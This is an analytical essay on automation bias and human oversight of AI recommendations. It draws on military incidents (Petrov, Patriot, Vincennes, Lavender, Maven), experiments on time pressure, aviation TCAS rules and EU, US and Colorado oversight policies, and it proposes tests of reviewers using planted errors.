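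A satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told the BBC that the system gave the alert its highest level of reliability. He had no fixed deadline, but US missiles would take about half an hour to arrive, and every minute he took left Soviet leaders less time to respond. Within minutes, he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

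Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the warning system was new and thought it had entered service too soon. Ground-based radar operators had seen nothing, but the rules required him to rely on the computer's readings. He was never certain, and once put the chances that the warning was real at about even.

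The earlier odds calculation suggests why his doubts were reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was one in 1,000. An alarm would then be false by odds of 100:1. If all false alarms showed only a few missiles, but only one in 20 real attacks began that way, an alarm showing a few missiles would be false by odds of 2,000:1. An alert can therefore have the highest stated reliability and still be very unlikely to be true.

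Petrov also had a different job from the Patriot crews. He did not control any weapons and had to decide what to tell his superiors. He had reasons to distrust his system, while the Army had kept similar information out of the Patriot crews' training. He also had minutes to wait for more evidence. His example therefore doesn't show that a sceptical Patriot crew would have held fire.

### Accidents as evidence

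Investigators examine accidents, but when a crew accepts a correct classification and destroys an incoming missile, the event usually gets only a line in a summary, and nobody reconstructs what each operator was thinking. There may be no record at all when a crew correctly rejects a false classification.

Suppose two air-defence units each receive 1,000 recommendations to fire, of which ten are wrong. The first unit catches eight of the wrong ones and has two accidents, while the second catches two and has eight. An inquiry into any of these accidents would find that the crew trusted a wrong classification. Someone who read only the accident reports, without records of the 990-odd decisions that did not end in an accident, could not tell how often either crew accepts bad advice, or whether accepting the system's recommendations saves more lives than it loses.

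Near misses would be useful evidence, but they are often recorded only as anecdotes. The Register (2004) quotes an account from the Iraq war in which a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" Nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. Petrov's case is also subject to selection bias, because his decision was correct, the stakes were extreme and the story eventually became public.

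Studying only one kind of accident can also push crews toward the opposite kind. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. The Navy then gave its commanders in the Gulf revised rules, stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The captain of the Vincennes was working under those rules 14 months later, when his ship shot down an Iranian airliner. The revision may have been right, but it meant a captain needed less evidence before firing.

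The inquiries show that trained crews can fire on a false classification within a minute, and that an experienced officer can fail to look at a correct number on his own console. They can't show how common either failure is.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The time available for a decision is disputed in the case of Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

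The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues judge that the claim of seconds-long decisions was "likely incorrect". They write that the use of Lavender instead reflected confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. They make this judgement in a footnote that cites only one Washington Post article from December 2024, so it is a reason for caution about the 20-second figure but doesn't refute the officers' accounts.

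Short reviews and permissive thresholds could also have existed together. Suppose a system scores many people, and commanders accept every name above a cut-off. A strict cut-off might give 1,000 names, 95% of them correct, and a looser one 3,000 names, 85% of them correct. The looser cut-off would raise the number of wrong names from 50 to 450. A short review that only confirms each target is a man would catch none of the men the system had wrongly marked.

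An officer who approves every name above an official cut-off may be following orders rather than showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about standard procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. Retraining individual officers would do little to correct this kind of error.

If the reviews did last 20 seconds, the limit probably came from the pace commanders wanted, because a list that builds up over weeks doesn't impose the kind of deadline that an incoming missile does. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly five weeks of work for 60 people. Twenty minutes might still be too little to check a person's identity properly, and some targets may have been within reach only briefly.

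### Targeting in the Iran war

Public accounts of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran describe extensive use of AI in choosing targets. The main system was Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps identify targets. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) says that Palantir built the version in use, which ran Anthropic's Claude and helped generate and prioritise targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that US Central Command used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes, instead of the hours or days it had once taken.

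These accounts show that AI sped up the work, but not how carefully people reviewed the results. The military could use the time saved in collecting and combining information to give commanders longer to judge each target, or to strike more targets. Before the war, an Army corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000, but a smaller staff also means fewer people who might notice a mistake. US policy, including a directive on autonomous weapons, calls for human judgement over the use of force, but this doesn't show how long that judgement took in a particular strike.

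The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, has become part of this debate. According to reporting in September 2026, any role AI played in the strike had not been disclosed, so it is not evidence that an operator accepted a wrong AI recommendation. The school could have been on a target list because of old intelligence, human error, AI error or a combination of these, and each would call for a different remedy.

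### Cadets against the public

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers record every decision, right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample came from an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), and included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

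Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice trials, they completed ten trials with time limits of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave a first answer, usually saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested, which they called high confidence, or as still in testing, which they called low confidence.

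The main results come from the five easier trials, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice trials | 52% | 77% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's right answer | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer. The percentages in the table understate how often people switched when the advice was wrong, because they include trials in which it was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the samples, they estimated switching rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets.

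Those rates include people whose first answer was already wrong, so the wrong advice could not have misled them. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, wrong advice overturned about 35% of the public's correct first answers and about 11% of the cadets'. The cadets' advantage is therefore probably larger than in the headline figures.

Kahn and colleagues' data don't support their further conclusion that the two groups were equally prone to "algorithm aversion", or rejecting correct advice. About half of the 516 cadet trials, or roughly 258, should have had correct advice. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, they would have disagreed with that advice in only about 60 trials, yet the table lists 229 rejections. The count seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and kept their answer, so it can't show how often either group rejected advice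 that would have helped.

The comparison also gives little evidence of why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. The cadets were also much better at the task than the public, whose first answers, judging from practice, were barely better than guesses. Advice that was right half the time was worse than the cadets' own judgement, so keeping their first answers was a good policy even if they never examined the advice.

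Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested, compared with 4.6% for the other adviser. The public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, but cadets switch less often than the public in both. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. The response was reasonable given what the cadets had been told, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so trusting it more could not have improved their decisions.

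All participants worked under short time limits, and Kahn and colleagues don't compare results at 7 and 10 seconds. They also don't make clear whether the clock was still running when participants gave their final answer. The study is therefore evidence about who follows wrong advice in a brief task, but not about how time pressure affects them.

### Four seconds to launch an attack

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) varied the time limit. In the study, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. They had either 4 or 15 seconds, and if they ran out of time, the next scenario began. In half of the conditions, an AI gave a recommendation after participants had seen the details of the scenario and before they decided.

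Participants attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified and in 1.8% of those where it clearly wasn't. In morally difficult scenarios, where attacking endangered civilians or infrastructure and holding back could endanger allied troops, they attacked 60.3% of the time. Salatino and colleagues report that neither the AI nor the time limit affected these rates. However, this analysis appears, from the reported statistics, to have included only about 28 of the 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

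After each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 69.1 with the AI and 75.2 without it. It was 73.3 with the 15-second limit and 70.8 with the 4-second limit. This drop was clearest in the morally difficult scenarios, where the rating fell from 73.8 to 70.3. These differences are statistically significant but small, and participants felt largely responsible in every condition.

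Salatino and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings under time pressure fit the idea that pressure leads to overreliance. But the paper doesn't report how accurate the AI was or how often participants agreed with it, so it doesn't measure overreliance. The ratings for each time limit also combine decisions made with and without the AI. People may feel less responsible for a decision made in four seconds, whoever or whatever advised them.

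An officer may feel slightly less responsible in the conditions where the organisation relies most on their judgement, though they won't necessarily judge worse. This matters for how militaries assign blame.

### New orders with 90 seconds left

The 2009 missile-planning experiment mentioned earlier, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, examined a slower military decision. Sixteen people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to match missiles to missions, either by hand or with an automated planner. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to make a new plan.

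Participants had twice the odds of calling on the planner more often in the high-pressure version (95% interval 1.16 to 3.42). The quality of the final plans did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the planner may have made up for the lost time, or that the pressure may have been too mild to matter. The experiment also had too few participants to rule out a real difference in quality.

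The time pressure coincided with a change of orders, so people may have turned to the planner because they had little time left, because their existing plan no longer fitted the priorities, or both. The planner also differed from a system that presents one confident answer. The researchers told participants that its plans would meet the fixed requirements but would probably not be the best available, so starting with one of its plans and improving it was a sensible strategy.

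The participant with the best score under high pressure accepted the automated plan and changed the assignment of two missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the planner once the orders changed, but had felt under too much pressure to think of it. Some had also avoided the planner from the start because they didn't know how it worked and expected to do better by hand. The researchers had the impression that these people struggled most when the orders changed.

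## Why written oversight policies do not predict these decisions

Governments and militaries often respond to the risk of bad machine recommendations by requiring a person to approve them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 doubted whether human approval is enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled military decisions. Their doubt is about what operators will do at a particular moment. A written oversight policy is a law, directive or company rule that requires human review of a system's outputs or gives a person authority over them. It contains little that would help predict an operator's decisions, and someone who had read only the policy could not estimate how many wrong recommendations an operator with ten seconds would catch.

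### What three policies specify

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, lending and policing as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. The Act also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

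Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as a face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. If each reviewer misses half of the wrong matches, the pair misses a quarter when their mistakes are independent, but still misses half when the second reviewer simply trusts the first.

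US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". It also requires that operators be trained and that trained operators can readily understand the controls. Some operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons need. The exemption reflects that a person may not have time to approve each shot, but the directive sets no minimum time for the supervising operator to notice and stop a mistaken one.

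Of the three sets of rules, only Colorado's new ones take the reviewer's time into account. They implement Senate Bill 26-189, a 2026 law on automated tools used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that the law doesn't exempt an organisation just because a person reviews each output. Coverage depends on whether the output "materially influences" the decision.

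The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two drafts of a test for whether a score, ranking or recommendation had influenced a decision. Both presumed influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it before or during the decision, and the decision was consistent with it. Employers and other users could rebut the presumption with evidence. Neither draft listed the time available for review as a factor. An interim draft in October kept the condition that the decision match the output, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

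The department adopted a revised version on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted Rule 6.2, which presumes influence when the employer has reviewed the output "before or during the decision-making process". In the accompanying hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but evidence of the manager's own review of the candidates can probably rebut it.

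An employer's evidence can now include that the decision-maker "had the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review, as well as the authority and expertise to carry it out. The standard doesn't set a number of minutes. The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the manager followed bad advice or whether the score changed the manager's mind.

The rules were not yet final in early December. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), they become final 20 days after publication, and a court order prevents the state from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

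| | EU Article 14 (with Article 26) | US Directive 3000.09 | Colorado's adopted rules, as Staney quotes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to disregard, reverse or stop | "Appropriate" human judgement over force | Authority to conduct an independent review |
| Competence | Training and understanding of the system | Training and understandable controls | Expertise in the subject |
| Time for each decision | Not specified | Not specified | "Reasonably necessary" |
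| System's stated confidence | Not specified | Not specified | Not listed |
| Order of advice and judgement | Not specified | Not specified | Presumption if seen before or during the decision |
| Length of the queue | Not specified | Not specified | Not listed |

California's narrower test for "human involvement", described in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), requires a reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A reviewer could have the required knowledge and authority but only 15 seconds per case. Someone applying the test would miss this problem unless they asked whether the reviewer could do any real analysis in that time.

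Ben Green found much the same gap in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies and compared the oversight they required with research on what people do. The evidence suggested that people are generally unable to perform that oversight. The policies concerned government decisions, many of them much slower than a decision to fire a missile, so the paper provides little direct evidence about deadlines. But it gives some reason to doubt that more time alone would make the policies work.

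### The power to override and its use

A rule can give every operator the same authority, but operators will use it at very different rates. Strickland and colleagues' participants rejected 73% of wrong recommendations, while only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers rejected a dangerous command, though both groups were free to refuse. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the gap shows that having the authority to refuse is a poor predictor of how often operators will do so.

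Operators still need the authority to reject a recommendation in order to correct one. But authority alone doesn't determine how often they do so, because training, time and the difficulty of the task can also affect the override rate.

How often reviewers change the outcome is a poor measure of oversight by itself, because a reviewer who overrides at random also changes outcomes. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at Colorado's October hearing asked whether a meaningful review is one that is independent and thorough or one that changes the result.

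Colorado counts a decision that contradicts the AI's output as rebuttal evidence that the output did not materially influence the decision. This makes sense for deciding whether the law should cover a decision, since a manager who hired the lowest-ranked candidate evidently didn't just follow the ranking. But a wrong override helps the employer's case as much as a right one, so a company that treated these overrides as a sign of good oversight could end up rewarding managers for rejecting good recommendations.

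### The reviewer in the rule and the reviewer at work

Oversight policies usually describe reviewers by qualities that change slowly, such as training and expertise. A reviewer's attention can change within an hour while their certificate of competence remains valid. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Parasuraman and Manzey showing that automation bias depends on workload, time limits, how critical an event seems and who is accountable for the task. It also tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of just helping with the analysis.

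Suppose a reviewer works an eight-hour shift. In each of seven hours, 50 recommendations arrive and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. In the remaining hour, 350 arrive and the catch rate falls to 20%. An inspector who visited for one randomly chosen hour would, on average, see a catch rate of 55%. But half of the day's recommendations arrive during the surge, so if errors are equally common throughout, the reviewer catches only 40% of the day's errors, and the inspector would overestimate how much protection the reviewer provides.

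Safety researchers describe this kind of gap as one between work as imagined and work as done. Erik Hollnagel helped popularise the distinction, building on an older one in French ergonomics between the task people are given and the activity they carry out. Work as imagined is the job as managers and rule-writers picture it, while work as done includes the interruptions, missing information and shortcuts of an ordinary day. The shortcuts aren't always failures, because people often have to adapt a procedure to get the work done at all.

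Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes a typical case. An employer receives several hundred applications, an AI tool ranks them, and the hiring manager mainly interviews the highest-ranked candidates. If 300 people apply and it takes five minutes to read an application properly, reading them all takes 25 hours. A manager with two hours can read 24, and the ranking will probably determine which 24. In practice, then, the manager reviews only the top of the ranking, not all of it as imagined, and may judge those 24 applications carefully without ever seeing a better candidate in 200th place.

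Colorado guarantees some rejected applicants a later, less hurried review. Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that, under the Act, the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. Staney reports that the employer must complete the review within 45 days and without help from AI. But applicants have to request it, and employers need to provide it only where it is commercially reasonable. The review could reveal errors that the first reviewer missed, but it can't help an operator who has to accept or reject a recommendation immediately.

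### What an approval record can show

An approval normally leaves the same record whether the operator spent ten minutes checking or clicked without reading. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) included sample wording for a notice to a student who had received only a partial scholarship. The student would read that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision", but would not learn whether the reviewer had looked at the bank statements behind it.

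Even the EU Act's two-person rule for biometric matches has a similar limitation. The system's log must identify the people who verified each result, and the Act's introductory text suggests that automatically logging their separate verifications could be enough. Such a log could record two confirmations even if neither person had compared the faces.

An inspector can learn little from one approval about how carefully a reviewer works. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of its errors and overturns 1% of its correct recommendations approves about 95% of all recommendations, while a careless reviewer approves all of them. One approval is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely to come from the careless reviewer as from the careful one. A run of 100 approvals is about 160 times as likely, because a careful reviewer would almost certainly have rejected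 at least one recommendation.

That longer record is informative only because the inspector knows that the system makes mistakes fairly often. If the system is right 99.9% of the time and a careful reviewer never overturns a correct recommendation, a careless reviewer is only about 1.08 times as likely as the careful one to approve 100 recommendations in a row. The more accurate the system is, the longer it takes to tell a careless reviewer from a careful one, which is why the approval rates of coding-agent users are so hard to interpret.

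Better records of what human reviewers considered would help. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked Colorado to require them in a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. A log might record which documents a reviewer opened, for how long, and any evidence the reviewer found against the recommendation. These records can show that a check was impossible, for example if the reviewer approved a 30-page file after four seconds. They are weaker evidence that a check was good. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment nearly always did some extra checking but still missed most of the hidden defects.

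### People misjudge their own reliance

What people say about automation can differ from how they use it, so an organisation whose records don't show how people decide may not find out by asking them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which nearly 275 students tried to find targets in images. The students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but when making decisions they were more likely to disregard help from an automated aid than from a person. A safeguard designed around their stated views would have guarded against too much reliance on the machine, when too little reliance was the more common problem.

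People also have trouble judging how well they are doing. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen had 554 online workers predict the behaviour of criminal defendants with help from a risk-assessment algorithm. The workers did worse than the algorithm even though they could see its predictions, and they couldn't effectively judge the accuracy of its predictions or their own. A reviewer with this problem might promise to override the algorithm only when confident of being right, and keep that promise without improving any decisions.

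Warnings don't reliably stop operators from trusting a machine too much. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object, and gives it as an example of people trusting machines even after being told not to. Most of those drivers would presumably have said beforehand that they would brake. The EU requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but an overseer can describe the bias correctly and still fail to notice it in a decision that feels obvious.

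Self-reports are still useful for learning about working conditions, because operators know whether they have to skip documents to keep up and which warnings they usually ignore. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most of the developers who said they reviewed code carefully also admitted to approving some actions without proper review. Asking about particular actions revealed a habit that a general question about careful review would have missed.

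None of these studies asked trained operators to predict how many wrong recommendations they would reject under a deadline, then compared their predictions with how many they actually rejected. The evidence gives good reason to distrust such predictions, but it doesn't show how large the error would be or whether operators would be too optimistic.

### Responsibility without control

A policy that gives the operator the final decision also makes it easy to blame the operator when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a passage that The Straits Times quotes, Elish writes that the human may become a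 component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities".

In the Patriot shootdowns, the crews had formal authority over the launch, but their training had not prepared them to question the system. Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar point about the disputed reports that analysts in Gaza reviewed targets in seconds. If the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target, they write, the resulting errors were examples of wrongful or malicious use of the system, not automation bias.

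Elish's argument is about who takes the blame, so it can't predict who will accept a recommendation. An operator who fears blame might check more carefully, or might follow the machine because a mistake is easier to defend when the machine made it too. Policies also don't have to put the burden on the operator. Colorado requires the employer, not the recruiter, to show that a review was independent, so the employer is responsible if recruiters had no time to review.

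Green raises a more serious objection for people who write policies, arguing that a promise of human oversight can lead a government to adopt a faulty algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, by making the algorithm seem acceptable. Suppose a tool wrongly denies benefits to 5% of applicants, and an agency approves it expecting caseworkers to catch 80% of the errors. The agency then expects 1% of applicants to be wrongly denied, but if caseworkers catch only 20% of the errors, the rate is 4%. The policy would have contributed to the harm by making the agency believe it had already dealt with most of the errors.

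### A rule that addresses the seconds

Aircraft collision avoidance is a useful test of the argument because its rules specify what pilots must do and how quickly. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. If a collision seems possible, TCAS warns the crew about the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

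On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations and noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued an instruction to descend.

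The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend. One pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the controller repeated the instruction to descend and the crew continued. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The accident is a case of under-reliance because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's wrong instruction instead of the correct one from TCAS.

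Germany's accident investigation bureau found in 2004 that incomplete and partly contradictory rules had contributed to the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision. International and national regulations, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' own procedures did not give crews clear, consistent guidance on what to do when the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) and a controller disagreed. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend when TCAS had instructed it to climb. The evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

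In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. TCAS calculates its advice on the assumption that pilots will begin to respond within five seconds, or within two and a half if it later strengthens or reverses the advisory.

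Under the checking model, it makes sense to require pilots to accept these advisories almost automatically. A pilot can learn little in five seconds about an aircraft that may be hidden by darkness or cloud, and so is unlikely to correct a wrong advisory. A wrong override is also unusually dangerous, because the other crew is probably manoeuvring on the assumption that this one will comply. A hiring manager has neither problem, so requiring managers to follow an AI's ranking immediately would make no sense.

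If written rules predict behaviour anywhere, they should do so here, because pilots are highly trained, practise these manoeuvres in simulators, and have little discretion under the rule. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used radar measurements from the Boston area to examine how pilots responded to instructions to climb in 2005 and 2006.

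| Response to an instruction to climb | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| As quick and as strong as TCAS assumes | 13% |
| In the right direction, but slower or weaker | 63% |
| In the opposite direction | 24% |

About three quarters of the pilots moved in the direction TCAS advised, but only about one in eight responded as the system's designers had assumed. Kuchar and Drumm suggest that some of those who went the other way could see the traffic and judged that they didn't need to follow the advice. US guidance has allowed this when a pilot can keep safely clear, so some of these departures were probably within the rules. The measurements come from one busy area and have no matching figures from before 2003, so they can't show how much the new international rule improved compliance.

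They do show that even a precise rule is a poor predictor of what people will do. The rule's precision still let researchers measure compliance, by comparing each aircraft's path with the required one and counting the differences. To measure compliance with "appropriate levels of human judgment", they would first have to decide what the phrase means.

Aviation authorities and manufacturers used this kind of evidence to change the equipment as well as the rules. One TCAS instruction, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", meant that pilots should climb or descend less steeply, but some did the opposite. A later version of TCAS replaced it with "level off, level off", and European regulators required airlines to install that version by December 2015. Airbus also developed an autopilot function that flies the manoeuvre. The pilot can still take over, but the aircraft no longer depends on the pilot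 responding correctly within five seconds.

### Duties, forecasts and required tests

Defenders of written policies reasonably reply that the policies were never meant to predict behavior. A speed limit doesn't predict how fast people drive, but it sets out drivers' duty to others and gives the police a reason to stop those who ignore it. An oversight rule similarly specifies who can stop a system and who must answer for its use. It can protect operators from punishment for refusing a dangerous recommendation. It may also require the training and controls that make refusal possible.

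The reply is right about what policies are for, but it doesn't justify citing a policy as evidence that errors will be caught. "A trained person reviews every recommendation" describes a duty, and it gives almost no support to a claim about performance such as "our reviewers catch nine out of ten errors". An organisation can comply fully with its policy and still be wrong about how many errors its reviewers catch.

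Policies can also require organisations to test how operators respond. Directive 3000.09 already calls for realistic testing of weapons before the military uses them, and the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. Tests under either requirement could include an operator using the system under a deadline, though neither sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that operators must catch. Green proposes requiring government agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and giving the public a chance to review that evidence.

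Such tests cost money, and Colorado's rules suggest how a law could deal with that. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that companies may decline to provide a human review if it isn't commercially reasonable, which depends on factors such as its cost, the potential harm to the consumer and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines must support its decision with specific evidence. A legislature could likewise require companies that do rely on human review to provide evidence that it catches mistakes. An occasional audit might be enough for small, reversible decisions, but a system that recommends surgery or missile launches would need a demanding test.

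### What a predictive test needs

Planted errors can support a specific claim about performance if there are enough of them. Suppose an organisation wants to show that its operators miss fewer than 10% of errors. If the true miss rate were exactly 10%, the chance of catching one planted error would be 0.9, and the chance of catching 29 in a row would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

If operators missed 10% or more of errors, they would catch all 29 planted errors less than 5% of the time. A perfect score on 29 errors therefore supports a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 28 falls just short, because operators who miss 10% would achieve it 5.2% of the time. Supporting a miss rate below 5% takes a perfect score on 59 errors, and supporting one below 1% takes 299.

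A test of 29 errors that allows no misses will also fail many good operators. An operator whose true miss rate is only 5% would fail it more than three times out of four. A longer test can allow a few misses and still support the same claim, as long as the organisation decides in advance how many to allow.

| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 5% | Chance of passing if it is 2% |
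|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |

Participants in Strickland and colleagues' experiment caught 73% of the aid's errors within eight seconds. At that rate, they would have about one chance in 9,000 of catching all 29 errors in a test. A failed test should be investigated before anyone blames the operators. They may need more time or better information, and if the system is usually right, they may still be making better decisions with it than without it.

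Operators could get a perfect score by rejecting every recommendation, so the test must also count how many correct ones they overturn. The share of errors should also be realistic. If the system is right 95% of the time, a test with 29 errors needs 551 correct recommendations. At eight seconds per recommendation, the test would take about 77 minutes, so it would also capture some of the effect of repetition.

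The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Rastogi and colleagues' participants rejected more planted errors when they had more time, so a perfect score under a generous time limit can't support a claim about a short one. The test should show recommendations with their usual stated confidence and at the usual point in the decision, since showing the AI's answer first can change the results. An organisation would need four sets of 29 errors, or 116 in all, to get separate assurance for each combination of two time limits and two levels of stated confidence.

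The type of planted error matters just as much. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study were good at spotting swapped digits but poor at spotting errors they could recognise only if they understood the reporting rules, so a test of swapped digits would greatly overstate how well they protected the company. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the system makes, and the organisation may first have to audit past recommendations to find out what those mistakes are.

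The calculation also assumes that each planted error is an independent test. If one operator faces all 29, finding the first few may make that person more alert to the rest. If 29 operators face one each and all catch it, the result supports a low average miss rate but is weak evidence about any individual. A team's average can look acceptable even if one member approves everything.

An organisation can check whether its test predicts operators' performance by comparing the result with later work. It might run the test in January, record the expected miss rate, and then have experts re-examine a random sample of decisions from March. If operators missed 8% of errors in the test but 40% in March, the test was probably too easy or too obvious. Hospitals and banks could use old cases for the test. Air-defence crews would have to take it in a simulator, because putting a false missile on a live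 display could get someone killed. However, crews who know that no real aircraft is at risk may not decide as they would in combat.
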